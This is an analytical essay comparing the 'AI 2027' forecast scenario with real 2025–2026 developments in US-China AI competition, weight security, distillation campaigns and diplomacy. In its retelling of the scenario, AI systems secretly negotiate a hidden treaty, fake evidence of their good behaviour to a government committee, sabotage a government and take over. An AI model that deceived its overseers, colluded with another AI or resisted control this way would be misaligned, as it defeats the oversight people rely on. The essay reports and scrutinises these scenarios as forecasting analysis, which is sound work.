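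In July that model secretly offers to betray China. The American AI agrees to give it a share of the resources in space, and the two draft a public treaty that hides their real one. The White House knows the real terms, but Beijing doesn't. Both countries again install a jointly designed Consensus-1. Around 2030 China's AI sabotages the government when it tries to suppress protests, the Communist Party falls in a bloodless coup, and most countries join a world government under obvious American control.

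### Who asks for a slowdown

In both endings of "AI 2027", human diplomats fail to reach a deal before the AIs negotiate one. China approaches the US about arms control in August 2027 and joins the public call for a pause in October. In the race ending, China then offers large concessions, which the US refuses in November. In the slowdown ending, China seeks a mutual slowdown, but talks fail in December and the President turns down a compromise in February. Both sides share responsibility for the December failure, because China refuses the Americans' most useful request, to see its model's weights.

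*AI 2027* reverses the usual argument for racing. Aschenbrenner expected a treaty to fail because China would cheat, and in the race model by Roussel and colleagues, the danger is that the laggard keeps going when the leader would like to pause. In *AI 2027*, the laggard wants to pause because it has too few chips to catch up and fears what the leader will do after winning, while the leader keeps going because it expects to win.

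The slowdown ending is better evidence than the race ending of how AI 2027 predicts people would act. In the race ending, Agent-5 is already managing the committee's opinion when China makes its offer, so it may be partly responsible for the refusal. In the slowdown ending, Safer-3 is on the humans' side and tells the President plainly that a deal is possible, but he still rejects it.

The reviewer at Inference Magazine found this "extremely unrealistic", arguing that great powers want a stable balance and that a government that believed it could undermine nuclear deterrence would be frightened, not jubilant. The objection seems right about the committee's mood, and probably about "We win, they lose", which risks nuclear war for a victory the US could mostly get by negotiation. It is less convincing about the refusal to pause, because the US held back from attacking the Soviet Union in the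 1950s but kept building nuclear weapons.

Kokotajlo and colleagues think that the main obstacle to a treaty is political. They list several ways to check compliance, from spying to devices on each chip that report what it is doing. The simplest is to have inspectors confirm that the chips are switched off. Each side would assume that the other had hidden some, but research depends on compute, so a country that hid 5 percent of its chips could do research only about 5 percent as fast. Agent-4 speeds up algorithmic progress 50 times, so the hidden chips would still allow progress at 2.5 times the ordinary rate, or about 15 months of ordinary progress from six months of cheating. That would be useful, but far short of the sudden breakout Aschenbrenner feared. Over a longer period, they expect the advantage to go to whichever side was better at smuggling and spying.

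Both treaties in AI 2027 are dishonest. In the race ending, the AIs deceive both governments, and in the slowdown ending, the White House helps deceive China's. The Chinese Communist Party gets the peace it asked for but loses power because of it, whereas a treaty between the humans in December 2027 would at least have left it in office.

### The plot without China

Suppose that China had no serious AI project and everything else in the story stayed the same. Some of the plot would be unaffected.

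| Turning point | What China contributes | What is left without China |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain automates its research | One of its two races | The race with other American companies |
| Theft of Agent-2 | The thief; a shorter lead and tighter secrecy | OpenBrain still keeps its best models from the public |
| Agent-4 becomes misaligned | Very little | All of it, since the cause is the training |
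| OpenBrain won't shelve Agent-4 | The main argument against a pause | Inconclusive evidence |
| The 6–4 vote | The fear of losing the lead | Inconclusive evidence and the voters' own interests |
| AI runs weapons programmes | Nearly the whole reason | Deployment in business and government |
| The AIs' peace deal | The second AI | Nothing |

Misalignment would clearly remain without the US–China rivalry. Agent-4's goals come from training that rewards impressive results and can't reliably recognise honesty, much as in Cotra's 2022 story. Haste makes the misalignment worse, but OpenBrain would also hurry to stay ahead of American competitors.

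OpenBrain's American competitors would be a much weaker reason to keep going after the warning in September. They are three to nine months behind OpenBrain when the story begins. In July 2027 they release models that approach what OpenBrain had in January, which puts them about six months behind, while DeepCent is only two months behind in August. OpenBrain could shelve Agent-4 for several months and still lead them. The other American companies also want regulation that would slow OpenBrain down, though only because they are losing. And Washington can order every American company to stop at once, which it can't do to DeepCent.

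Without competition from China, the committee members would have two reasons left to continue. The evidence is circumstantial, and the company's leaders and senior defence officials would lose a lot of power by slowing down, as the summary on the AI 2027 website points out. An angry public, a hostile Congress and their own safety team would be pressing them to slow down anyway. Only two members would need to change their votes, and they probably would.

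Without the arms build-up, AI 2027 might not end very differently. The build-up doesn't start until 2028, and by the end of November 2027 Agent-5 has already won over the committee with faked evidence of its good behaviour. AI 2027 describes December 2027 as probably the last month in which humans had a plausible chance of controlling their future. Without the build-up, Agent-5 would have to get its robots by promising profits instead of victory, which might take longer. The plot therefore needs China mainly to explain why people who have seen the warning keep going, which scenarios before 2023 had explained poorly, and much less to explain how the AI then takes over.

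In the slowdown ending, the race between American companies stops but the race with China continues. The President merges the American projects in November 2027, leaving OpenBrain with no domestic competitor. OpenBrain still builds superintelligence before its alignment researchers are ready, and the only reason in the story is competition from its Chinese rival, DeepCent.

This test may overstate how much the rivalry matters, because people can cite a rival to justify what they already want. According to the website's summary, Agent-5 uses the race as an excuse to get itself deployed more widely, which the humans "wanted to do anyways". Without China, some of them would probably find another excuse, such as curing diseases or protecting their investors.

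Removing China would also give OpenBrain more time, but the company would still have to work out how to use it. Researchers succeed in building Safer-2, the first aligned model in the story, because they can read Safer-1's reasoning and try different training methods until one produces the right goals. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that this ending makes optimistic technical assumptions. If those assumptions are too optimistic, a pause would have to last much longer than the few months it takes in the story. In July 2026 several of them published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which describes the course they would prefer.

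### The dates since publication

The year in the title was the authors' most likely year for AGI. Their medians, the dates by which they thought AGI was as likely as not, were somewhat later. Lifland's median for an AI that could do all of a top company's coding was 2030. In July 2025 they revised their forecasting model, which pushed its median back by a year and a half. Newspapers treated later revisions as a retreat, and the Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (January 2026) objected that such articles contained substantial errors.

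*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then brought Kokotajlo's median forecast for automated coding closer again, from late 2029 to mid-2028. Automated coding here means the point at which a leading company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work. The length of the programming tasks that new models could complete had grown faster than the forecasters expected. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that their forecasts had moved only slightly earlier.

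The largest change in the forecasts came on 10 November 2026, after METR estimated Anthropic's speed. Lifland and colleagues calculated that, if METR is right, AI is already speeding up research as much as the story has it doing five months later. Until then Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a 50 percent chance that an AI able to replace a company's whole research staff would arrive before 2029. They all now think it will probably arrive in 2027. In the story it arrives in August 2027.

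METR wouldn't be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. At 1.3 times, the real speed-up from AI would be about what the story has in early 2026, so reality would be behind the story instead of ahead. The November forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows down by much, and whether to slow down is what the committee in the story has to decide.

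## Stolen model weights, in the stories and on the record

The committee in *AI 2027* has a lead of only about two months to protect because Chinese spies copied Agent-2's weights in February 2027. Before the theft, DeepCent was about six months behind. A theft lets a writer create a close race overnight without explaining how a country with far fewer chips caught up by itself. Because the thief is a foreign government, the President has to respond, and a company's research schedule becomes a matter of national security. After that no lead feels safe, because the next model could also be stolen.

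Model weights are worth stealing because they contain the results of nearly all the expensive work of building a model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American research organisation RAND, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with the weights would need only the model's architecture, which they might be able to work out from the weights, and the compute to run it. At the time, that compute cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

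### RAND's five levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at leading AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from guessing passwords to bribery and military takeover. They sorted attackers into five classes by money, time and skill, and defined a security level for each class. A system at a given level can probably stop the matching class of attacker and all weaker ones.

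| Level | Attacker it should stop | Resources behind one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 and several days |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 and several weeks |
| 3 | Major criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Up to $1 million and several months |
| 4 | Routine operations by state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Up to $10 million, a year and about 100 people |
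| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Up to $1 billion, several years and about 1,000 people |

The experts agreed much more about what amateurs and criminals can do than about what states can do, so the scale is least certain at levels 4 and 5, the ones that matter for a story about China.

### Where the companies stand

AI companies don't publish their security level, as a speaker noted in *Security*, a talk hosted by the research group FAR.AI, so outsiders have to estimate it. Jeffrey Ladish, of the nonprofit Palisade Research, put most of them at level 2 or 3 in a 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. He thought reaching level 5 might take five years but wouldn't require new fundamental science. By 2026 *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter analysis, put the leading companies at about level 3, which should keep out criminals but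 not an intelligence service determined to steal the weights.

The companies' own commitments were not much stronger. Anthropic described its security standard as strong protection against most attackers, but not against state programmes that specifically target the company. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a post comparing the companies' plans, found that only Anthropic said it wanted to keep states out, and that the company didn't seem on track to do so in time. Google DeepMind planned for level 4 at most, and only once AI could do all of its research at a competitive cost. OpenAI hadn't yet written its standard.

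Anthropic had committed to having state-proof security by the time AI was dramatically speeding up the company's progress. In the post, that means algorithms improving at roughly 2.5 times the usual rate. METR estimated in November that the company was progressing about twice as fast overall as it used to. If algorithms account for half of progress and the rest hasn't sped up, algorithms must be improving about three times as fast. Anthropic may have revised the commitment since, and METR's range is wide, but on these figures the deadline may already have passed.

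Nobody has a finished plan for security level 5 either. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in 2026, is a first revision of a draft. Members of the RAND team have proposed a national sprint to reach that level in an essay for the think tank IFP. They see this as the state's job, as Aschenbrenner did in 2024 when he warned that the labs were highly vulnerable to Chinese spies.

### The forecast behind AI 2027

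In the supplement *Security Forecast* (2025), Romeo Dean, one of the scenario's five co-authors, works out how the theft could happen. Dean rates a company separately on how well it protects its weights and its research secrets. To reach a given level for weights, the company must have a 95 percent chance of stopping the attacker matched to that level from taking its best model within two months.

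| | Dec 2025 | Dec 2026 | Apr 2027 | Aug 2027 | Dec 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the best model, in terabytes | 4 | 8 | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| OpenBrain's level for weights | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| DeepCent's level for weights | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

A file of several terabytes is hard to move out of a data centre unnoticed. In the forecast, the file starts to shrink during 2027 because AI researchers find ways to get the same ability from a smaller model, and OpenBrain has to improve its security partly to make up for that. The forecast of level 3 for December 2026 agrees with the estimate in *Closing the AI Security Gap*, although both are rough judgements.

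In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, OpenBrain keeps some fast connections out of its data centres even after the theft, although closing them all would be the simplest robust defence. Its training runs span several sites that have to exchange weights quickly, and slowing those links would delay research too much. OpenBrain adds monitoring and another layer of encryption to these links and closes most of its other outside connections. Before the theft, its security team couldn't get approval for most measures that might slow research.

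DeepCent has less of this problem because it works at a single sealed site, so Dean forecasts that it will reach level 4 first, though a single site is also easier to sabotage.

Dean based several of his estimates on polls at AI security workshops. At one in Berkeley in November 2024, 21 of 27 respondents agreed that a state would most likely steal a leading American model's weights before 2030, and two disagreed. Seventeen thought no company would reach level 5 unless the government both pushed and helped it. Workshop attendees probably worry about theft more than most security professionals do, but they also know more about these companies' defences.

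In a later poll, ten participants put the chance that the US government would find out within a month about a theft in 2027 at 47 percent on average. Dean raised this slightly and has the government find out. If the poll is right, OpenBrain was about as likely to carry on for weeks believing it was six months ahead. In that case, Washington would not have retaliated, and a president deciding whether to slow down would have relied on a lead that no longer existed.

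### Leaks, breaches and prosecutions

RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The cases were a Meta language model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Anyone could copy both models from the public internet, so neither leak gave one country an advantage.

No known breach at a leading American company has involved stolen weights. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a hacker who reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messages in 2023 and obtained private information about its technology. In April 2026 an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview on the day the company released the model to a few selected partners. This was a serious lapse, but a company can cut off such access as soon as it notices, whereas nobody can take back copied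 weights.

In the best-known prosecution, American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, in 2024 with taking hundreds of confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with companies in China. A jury convicted him in January 2026. Prosecutors also charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers containing advanced American chips to China, according to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China.

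Documents and ideas are much easier to steal than weights. Dean estimates that a month's most valuable research secrets would fit into 10 kilobytes, a few pages of text, and that about a thousand employees at a leading company could probably reproduce many of them from memory. He says stealing secrets takes about a million times less data than stealing weights, but his own figures, a kilobyte and two terabytes, differ by a factor of two billion. He also assumes that by the end of 2026 around 1 percent of the OpenBrain staff with access to these secrets, 20 people out of 2,000, are leaking them to China. He started from the share of spies in the Manhattan Project, and there is no public evidence of infiltration on that scale at a real company.

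Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extended the five levels to this kind of knowledge in the RAND study *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*. They found 44 ways to steal it, some as simple as a short conversation or a glance at a screen. Their main remedy is to divide the knowledge so that few people have all of it. Keeping out a capable state might also require isolated buildings and limits on travel and remote work, which may be hard to impose on researchers who could take a job elsewhere.

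### Sixteen million conversations

Distillation can copy a model's abilities without access to its weights or help from a spy. On 23 February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese laboratories of using its Claude models to train their own. It counted over 16 million exchanges through approximately 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot, and just over 150,000, less than 1 percent of the total, to DeepSeek, the most famous of the three.

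That is fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy customer might have. Anthropic recognised the campaigns by what the accounts had in common, such as huge numbers of similar requests aimed at the same few skills. Much of the traffic came through services that resell access to Claude, because Anthropic doesn't sell it in China. The company said it had traced each campaign to a particular laboratory with high confidence. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

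That same month, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, Just Security reports. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest such campaign against it so far, and at the end of September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling its models on a wide scale (Ruberry 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

The American government also took up the charge in September, when NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". Being aware of the extraction is a weaker charge than directing it, and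 in the scenarios the Chinese state plans and carries out the theft itself.

Distillation also gives the copier much less than theft does. A thief can run the stolen model at once and train it further, while a laboratory that distils has only examples of the model's answers and needs its own chips and a fairly good model to learn from them. It also can't copy a model it can't query. OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 from the public, so DeepCent can't distil it and has to steal the weights. Distillation can keep a laboratory close behind the leader, as MiniMax's quick switch to the newer Claude suggests, but it is a poor way to overtake.

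### Is it an attack?

Anthropic calls distillation a widely used and legitimate method, and AI companies routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. It objects to rivals distilling its models through false accounts and against its terms. Fortune (2026) asked where the offence ends and standard industry practice begins. Anthropic's *2028* calls these campaigns "industrial espionage" but also asks Congress to clarify that they are illegal, which suggests that the law is less settled than the term implies.

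The line is especially hard to draw when the copier never uses the American model directly. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, notes that direct campaigns may be simple enough to stop, but buying other people's conversations with a model is much harder to prevent. A laboratory that buys such transcripts may get the same training data without opening any false accounts.

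In *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Jeffrey Ding of the ChinAI newsletter calls the claim that Chinese laboratories depend on distillation one of Anthropic's unfounded assumptions. He cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's argument that the company's broad language could hurt American AI development too. He also doubts that Anthropic is the right company to complain, since it recently paid $1.5 billion to settle accusations of pirating half a million books. The point about hypocrisy is fair, but it doesn't affect whether the laboratories did what Anthropic says or how much it helped them.

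Chinese replies have mostly questioned American motives. Alibaba had not responded when the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, covered the June accusation. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quoted Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, as saying that the whole industry uses distillation and the Americans were trying to "kick away the ladder". By September China was warning of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain its AI models.

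The least certain part of the dispute is how much the copying matters. The American agencies say distillation is the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures don't measure distillation's role in China's AI sector. Counting exchanges shows how much a laboratory took, but not how much worse its model would have been without them.

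ByteDance, which owns TikTok, is a partial comparison. Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*, reports that the company's founder, Zhang Yiming, barred researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result. So he expected distillation to help, but the report doesn't show how much the ban slowed ByteDance.

Both sides of the argument over export controls can use the dispute. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs Bite* (2026) reports that the spread of distillation could weaken the controls, since a lab can make up for missing chips by drawing on American models. Anthropic replies that large-scale distillation also requires advanced chips, so the controls limit it too. Anthropic has long supported export controls and competes with the companies it accuses. These interests are reason for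 caution about its claims of how much Chinese progress depends on American models, but not reason to dismiss its account logs.

Some copying also happens openly in the other direction. Chinese laboratories often publish their models' weights, although Anthropic thinks they are starting to keep the best ones private. ChinAI notes that the American search company Perplexity has offered its customers Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and a version of DeepSeek's R1 with the censorship trained out. The United States has no need to steal weights that anyone can download, so in this period weight theft only makes sense as something China would do to the United States.

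### Thefts that nobody has announced

As of December 2026, no state was publicly known to have stolen a leading American model's weights. The known copying was done through customer accounts, an employee's files and smuggled servers. Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo were right that China's AI sector would draw heavily on American work, but the public evidence suggests this has happened gradually, not through a single theft that closed the gap.

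A secret theft could easily be missing from that evidence. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-funded state operations they knew of had never become public. Such intrusions usually go undiscovered for years. If someone thought there was a 30 percent chance that a state had already stolen a leading model, and that one in five such thefts would be public by now, hearing of no theft should lower that estimate only to about 26 percent. If they expected half of such thefts to be public, it should fall to about 18 percent.

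The distillation campaigns are somewhat better evidence. MiniMax would hardly have needed 13 million exchanges with Claude if it had had the weights, so any stolen copy had probably not reached the company. But the campaigns don't rule out that an intelligence service kept a stolen model for its own hacking.

The record also comes from years when companies sold access to most of their best models soon after building them, and a rival could learn a great deal as a customer. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, and in the June letter it said distillation was helping China approach that model's abilities. If companies begin to keep their strongest models entirely to themselves, as OpenBrain does, rivals will be unable to distil them, and stealing the weights will become much more attractive.

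## China's AI effort compared with the stories, 2025–2026

In *AI 2027*, China "wakes up" to AGI in mid-2026 and starts to nationalise AI research. At that point it is about six months behind OpenBrain and has about 12 percent of the world's AI compute. Both figures look about right, but by December 2026 there was no public sign of the nationalisation.

### How many months behind

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single index. Every model at the top of that index since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. The gap was near its smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1 four months after OpenAI's o1. It then widened again. In December 2025, DeepSeek's V3.2 scored 144.6, slightly below the 146.8 of OpenAI's o3, released that April, though the margins of error overlap.

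In the most careful single measurement, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an American government testing body, put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the best American models in May 2026 (CAISI 2026). CAISI estimated each model's ability and each task's difficulty from which models solved which tasks. DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of only two months.

The choice of tests accounts for the difference. V4 scored 90 percent on GPQA, a public science test, against 96 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private, V4 scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Developers can tune a model to public tests, so the private result is probably the better guide. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also writes the export controls, so it has a stake in the results. But it chose its tests before seeing the results, and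 it reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA score.

On 16 July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) described it as closing the gap. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, quoted in the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, argued that China had caught up and that the usual estimate of a six-to-eight-month lag was out of date. K3's best result was in website coding, which is rated by having people compare two models' work and pick the one they prefer. It scored 1,679 against 1,631 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to The Decoder. If those ratings work like chess ratings, people preferred K3 to Fable 5 about 57 percent of the time.

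K3 did much worse elsewhere. It solved about 39 percent of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a test of expert mathematics, while some American models solved close to 90 percent. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly worse at hacking than the newest American models. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed that it was six months behind overall, and at least four months behind.

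| Comparison | Gap in months |
|---|---|
| Best Chinese and American models, average since 2023 | 7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier, spring 2026 | About 8 |
| Open-weight models and the frontier, British government estimate | 4–7, down from 6–10 in early 2025 |
| Kimi K3 and the frontier, one commentator's guess, July 2026 | At least 4, probably 6 |
| DeepCent and OpenBrain in *AI 2027*, mid-2026 | 6 |

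The British estimate, which The Decoder reports, covers all models with downloadable weights, but the strongest of those have mostly been Chinese.

Other reports give the gap in percent. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 percent in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3 percent. Percentages are a poor guide to how far behind China is in time because they depend heavily on the test. V4 was six points behind GPT-5.5 on one of CAISI's tests and 34 points behind on another.

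So the story's forecast of a six-month gap was good. The real gap may not be comparable to the one in the story, though, because all these measurements compare released models, while OpenBrain's lead is in models it keeps to itself. In April, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, which suggests that the lead inside the laboratories may be longer than the tests show.

A month of lead also represents more progress as research speeds up. As thezvi put it, "the months are denser now". At the doubled pace that METR estimates for Anthropic, a six-month lead represents a year of ordinary progress. The gap in months could therefore shrink while the gap in ability stays the same.

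### Chips at home and chips abroad

The 12 percent is harder to check, since the available estimates each cover only part of China's compute and come from an interested party. In its *2028* paper, Anthropic cites an analysis that expects Huawei's chips to provide 4 percent as much processing power as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. The paper also cites a study in which the US would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightens its controls.

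Anthropic's ratio of 11 to 1 would give China about 8 percent of the world's compute if the two countries owned all of it, and less if other countries were counted. *AI 2027* has a slightly smaller US lead, 7 to 1 in August 2027. But Anthropic's ratio assumes tighter controls than existed when it published the paper, so 12 percent for mid-2026 is still plausible.

If Huawei's output is 4 percent of Nvidia's, it makes less than 4 percent of the world's new AI compute, because Google and Amazon make chips too. For China to get 12 percent of that compute, more than two thirds of its share would have to come from other Chinese chipmakers or from abroad.

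Chinese companies get a lot of their computing power from abroad, and they don't need to smuggle chips to do it. They can rent time on Nvidia chips in data centres outside China. On 19 November 2026 the Commerce Department began requiring licences for Chinese companies to use large amounts of this computing power. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases and expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas access, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November. Better American defences against distillation had already delayed it, and the new rule could push it into 2027.

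These accounts come from unnamed people, and a company that wants looser rules has a reason to describe the damage as severe. The accounts still suggest that the gap could grow. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, projected that the lag could reach nine months.

In "AI 2027", DeepCent works from a sealed site at Tianwan, but real Chinese companies were renting computers that Washington could deny them with a licensing rule. A government preparing for a confrontation over AGI would have tried to avoid that dependence, although China had so few chips at home that it may have had little choice.

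In July 2026 the food-delivery company Meituan said it had trained its LongCat-2.0 model entirely on Chinese-made processors, and Fortune (2026) reported that the model matched what OpenAI and Anthropic had released in February. One large training run shows that Chinese chips can be used to train such a model, but not that China can make enough of them for several companies at once, which was the question Aschenbrenner left open in 2024.

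Aschenbrenner was right that China could add electricity quickly, but this has mattered less than he expected so far because chips are the constraint. *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (Klaassen and McDonald, 2026) reports that China's electricity demand grew by roughly 600 terawatt-hours in 2024, against about 130 in the US. China's increase is equivalent to about 68 gigawatts of extra supply running day and night, two thirds of the 100 gigawatts Aschenbrenner thought a trillion-dollar cluster would need. If China could make chips in large numbers, it could probably power them faster than the US could.

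### One project or dozens of companies

Centralisation is the part of the stories that has matched events least. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American developers with a changing group of dozens of Chinese ones. The strongest Chinese model has also changed repeatedly. CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and found it the most capable Chinese model yet. DeepSeek's V4 took that place in April 2026. In June a Z.AI model led a global ranking for programming agents, and in July Moonshot released K3.

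These companies compete for customers and investors. Fortune reported that K3's release sent a listed competitor's shares down 40 percent in two days. It would be hard to explain why Beijing allowed this if it were merging the companies into one project.

A secret project could exist alongside the companies, but one on the scale of DeepCent would leave traces. China has so few chips that if one site took most of the new ones, as Tianwan does in the story, other developers would release large models late or stop releasing them. Some releases were running late in November 2026, but American restrictions are enough to explain those delays. A smaller project, with perhaps a tenth of the country's chips, would be much harder to detect.

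### Spreading AI through the economy, or racing quietly

China's official policy mostly concerns the use of AI. The AI Plus (AI+) initiative gives high priority to integrating advanced AI into the economy and government. Anthropic's paper describes the plan the same way, though Anthropic thinks the Communist Party is highly motivated to lead in AI.

Klaassen and McDonald make the fullest case that China is running a different race. They argue that Beijing treats AI as infrastructure, and that a country gains more from using good models widely than from having slightly better ones. China uses more industrial robots than the rest of the world combined. It has 18 fully automated port terminals and is building 27 more, and DeepSeek's models are in 260 hospitals. In one survey, 72 percent of people in China said they trusted AI, compared with 32 percent in the US.

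Their evidence is uneven. Robots and automated ports would spread whether or not Beijing also wanted AGI, and much of that machinery has little to do with language models. They complain that only 40 percent of American and European firms have adopted AI but give no Chinese figure for comparison. They are also trying to persuade Western governments to take safety and public trust seriously, and the claim that China is winning through deployment helps their case.

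The main evidence for a quiet race is how hard China is working to offset the chip controls. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and government documents and found increasingly sophisticated ways of training Chinese models on the output of American ones, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Anthropic says that the state has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips, and that the army is buying commercial models, including DeepSeek's, to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support cyberattacks.

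This is good evidence that China wants strong AI and wants its army to have it. But an army that buys a commercial model is adopting AI just as hospitals and ports are meant to under AI Plus, and a company will copy a better competitor to make money whether or not its government wants AGI. Moonshot's plan to let anyone download K3 also weakens the case for a quiet race. Alvin Graylin told DW that publishing models lets Chinese laboratories enlist the rest of the world in improving and testing them. That makes sense for a company that is behind, but a government that thought it was close to a decisive advantage would hardly allow it.

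Both cases are compatible with a leadership that takes AI seriously but is unconvinced about superintelligence. Those leaders might change their minds. If they did, and China had the chips, it could switch to racing fairly quickly, because it has spread AI through its factories and has electricity to spare. China therefore seems not to have started the race described in the stories by 2026, but to have been in a position to start one.

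### How Chinese readers met AI 2027

Chinese reactions to *AI 2027* offer slight evidence about whether the Chinese government had recognized the importance of AI. Researchers who searched Chinese platforms just after the scenario appeared found nine items from 4 to 7 April 2025: an article that ran on two mainstream news sites, a forum thread, two videos and five blog posts.

Many accounts of AI 2027 concentrated on the technology. A mainstream article removed every reference to China from its timeline, so Agent-2 arrives in March 2027 through an "algorithmic breakthrough" and nobody steals it. A video interview with two of the scenario's authors stopped before the section on the race with China. Two blog posts also dropped DeepCent and the rivalry, although one kept the line about China waking up in mid-2026 and joked that it had woken ahead of schedule.

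A blog post that called the scenario science fiction discussed both the theft and Taiwan. In a forum thread with more than 155,000 views, many people objected that the story made China the villain, and some suspected it was meant to influence American policy.

The researchers proposed that censorship might signal how China's leaders view AGI. If the leaders came to see it as vital to national security, they might block forecasts like *AI 2027* more consistently. In April 2025, readers in China could still open the *AI 2027* website without special software.

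Nine items can't support much of this. They cover four days, and several repeat the same mistake about the document's length, which suggests that the writers copied one another. Outsiders can't tell whether a nervous blogger, an editor or an official made the cuts. One post had only 24 views two weeks later, so the authorities may not have noticed it. In the scenario, China wakes up more than a year after these items appeared, so a relaxed attitude in April 2025 is as consistent with the scenario as with the sceptics' view. A second search in late 2026 would provide more evidence.

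### What the two governments have agreed

The US and Chinese governments started talking about AI earlier, and with much less at stake, than in the stories, where serious talks begin when it is nearly too late. According to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), the talks planned for September 2026 were to be the first AI dialogue under the Trump administration, so there was none in 2025.

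The agreement to hold them came in May 2026, during Trump's visit to Beijing, the first by an American president since 2017. Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* describes "constructive exchanges" on AI and a decision to open an intergovernmental dialogue. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* found that the leaders had discussed AI only lightly and that neither side's official summary explicitly mentioned their rivalry in technology.

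China and the United States made more definite commitments during Xi's state visit to Washington in September. They agreed to a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round due in November, and to a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The White House text calls it the "Super Intelligence" dialogue, while the Chinese text calls it the AI dialogue, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating.

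Before the visit, Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese commentators thought Washington wanted talks because it feared losing its advantage, and that they expected it to tighten its controls anyway. They were right about the controls, as the rule on overseas computing took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen.

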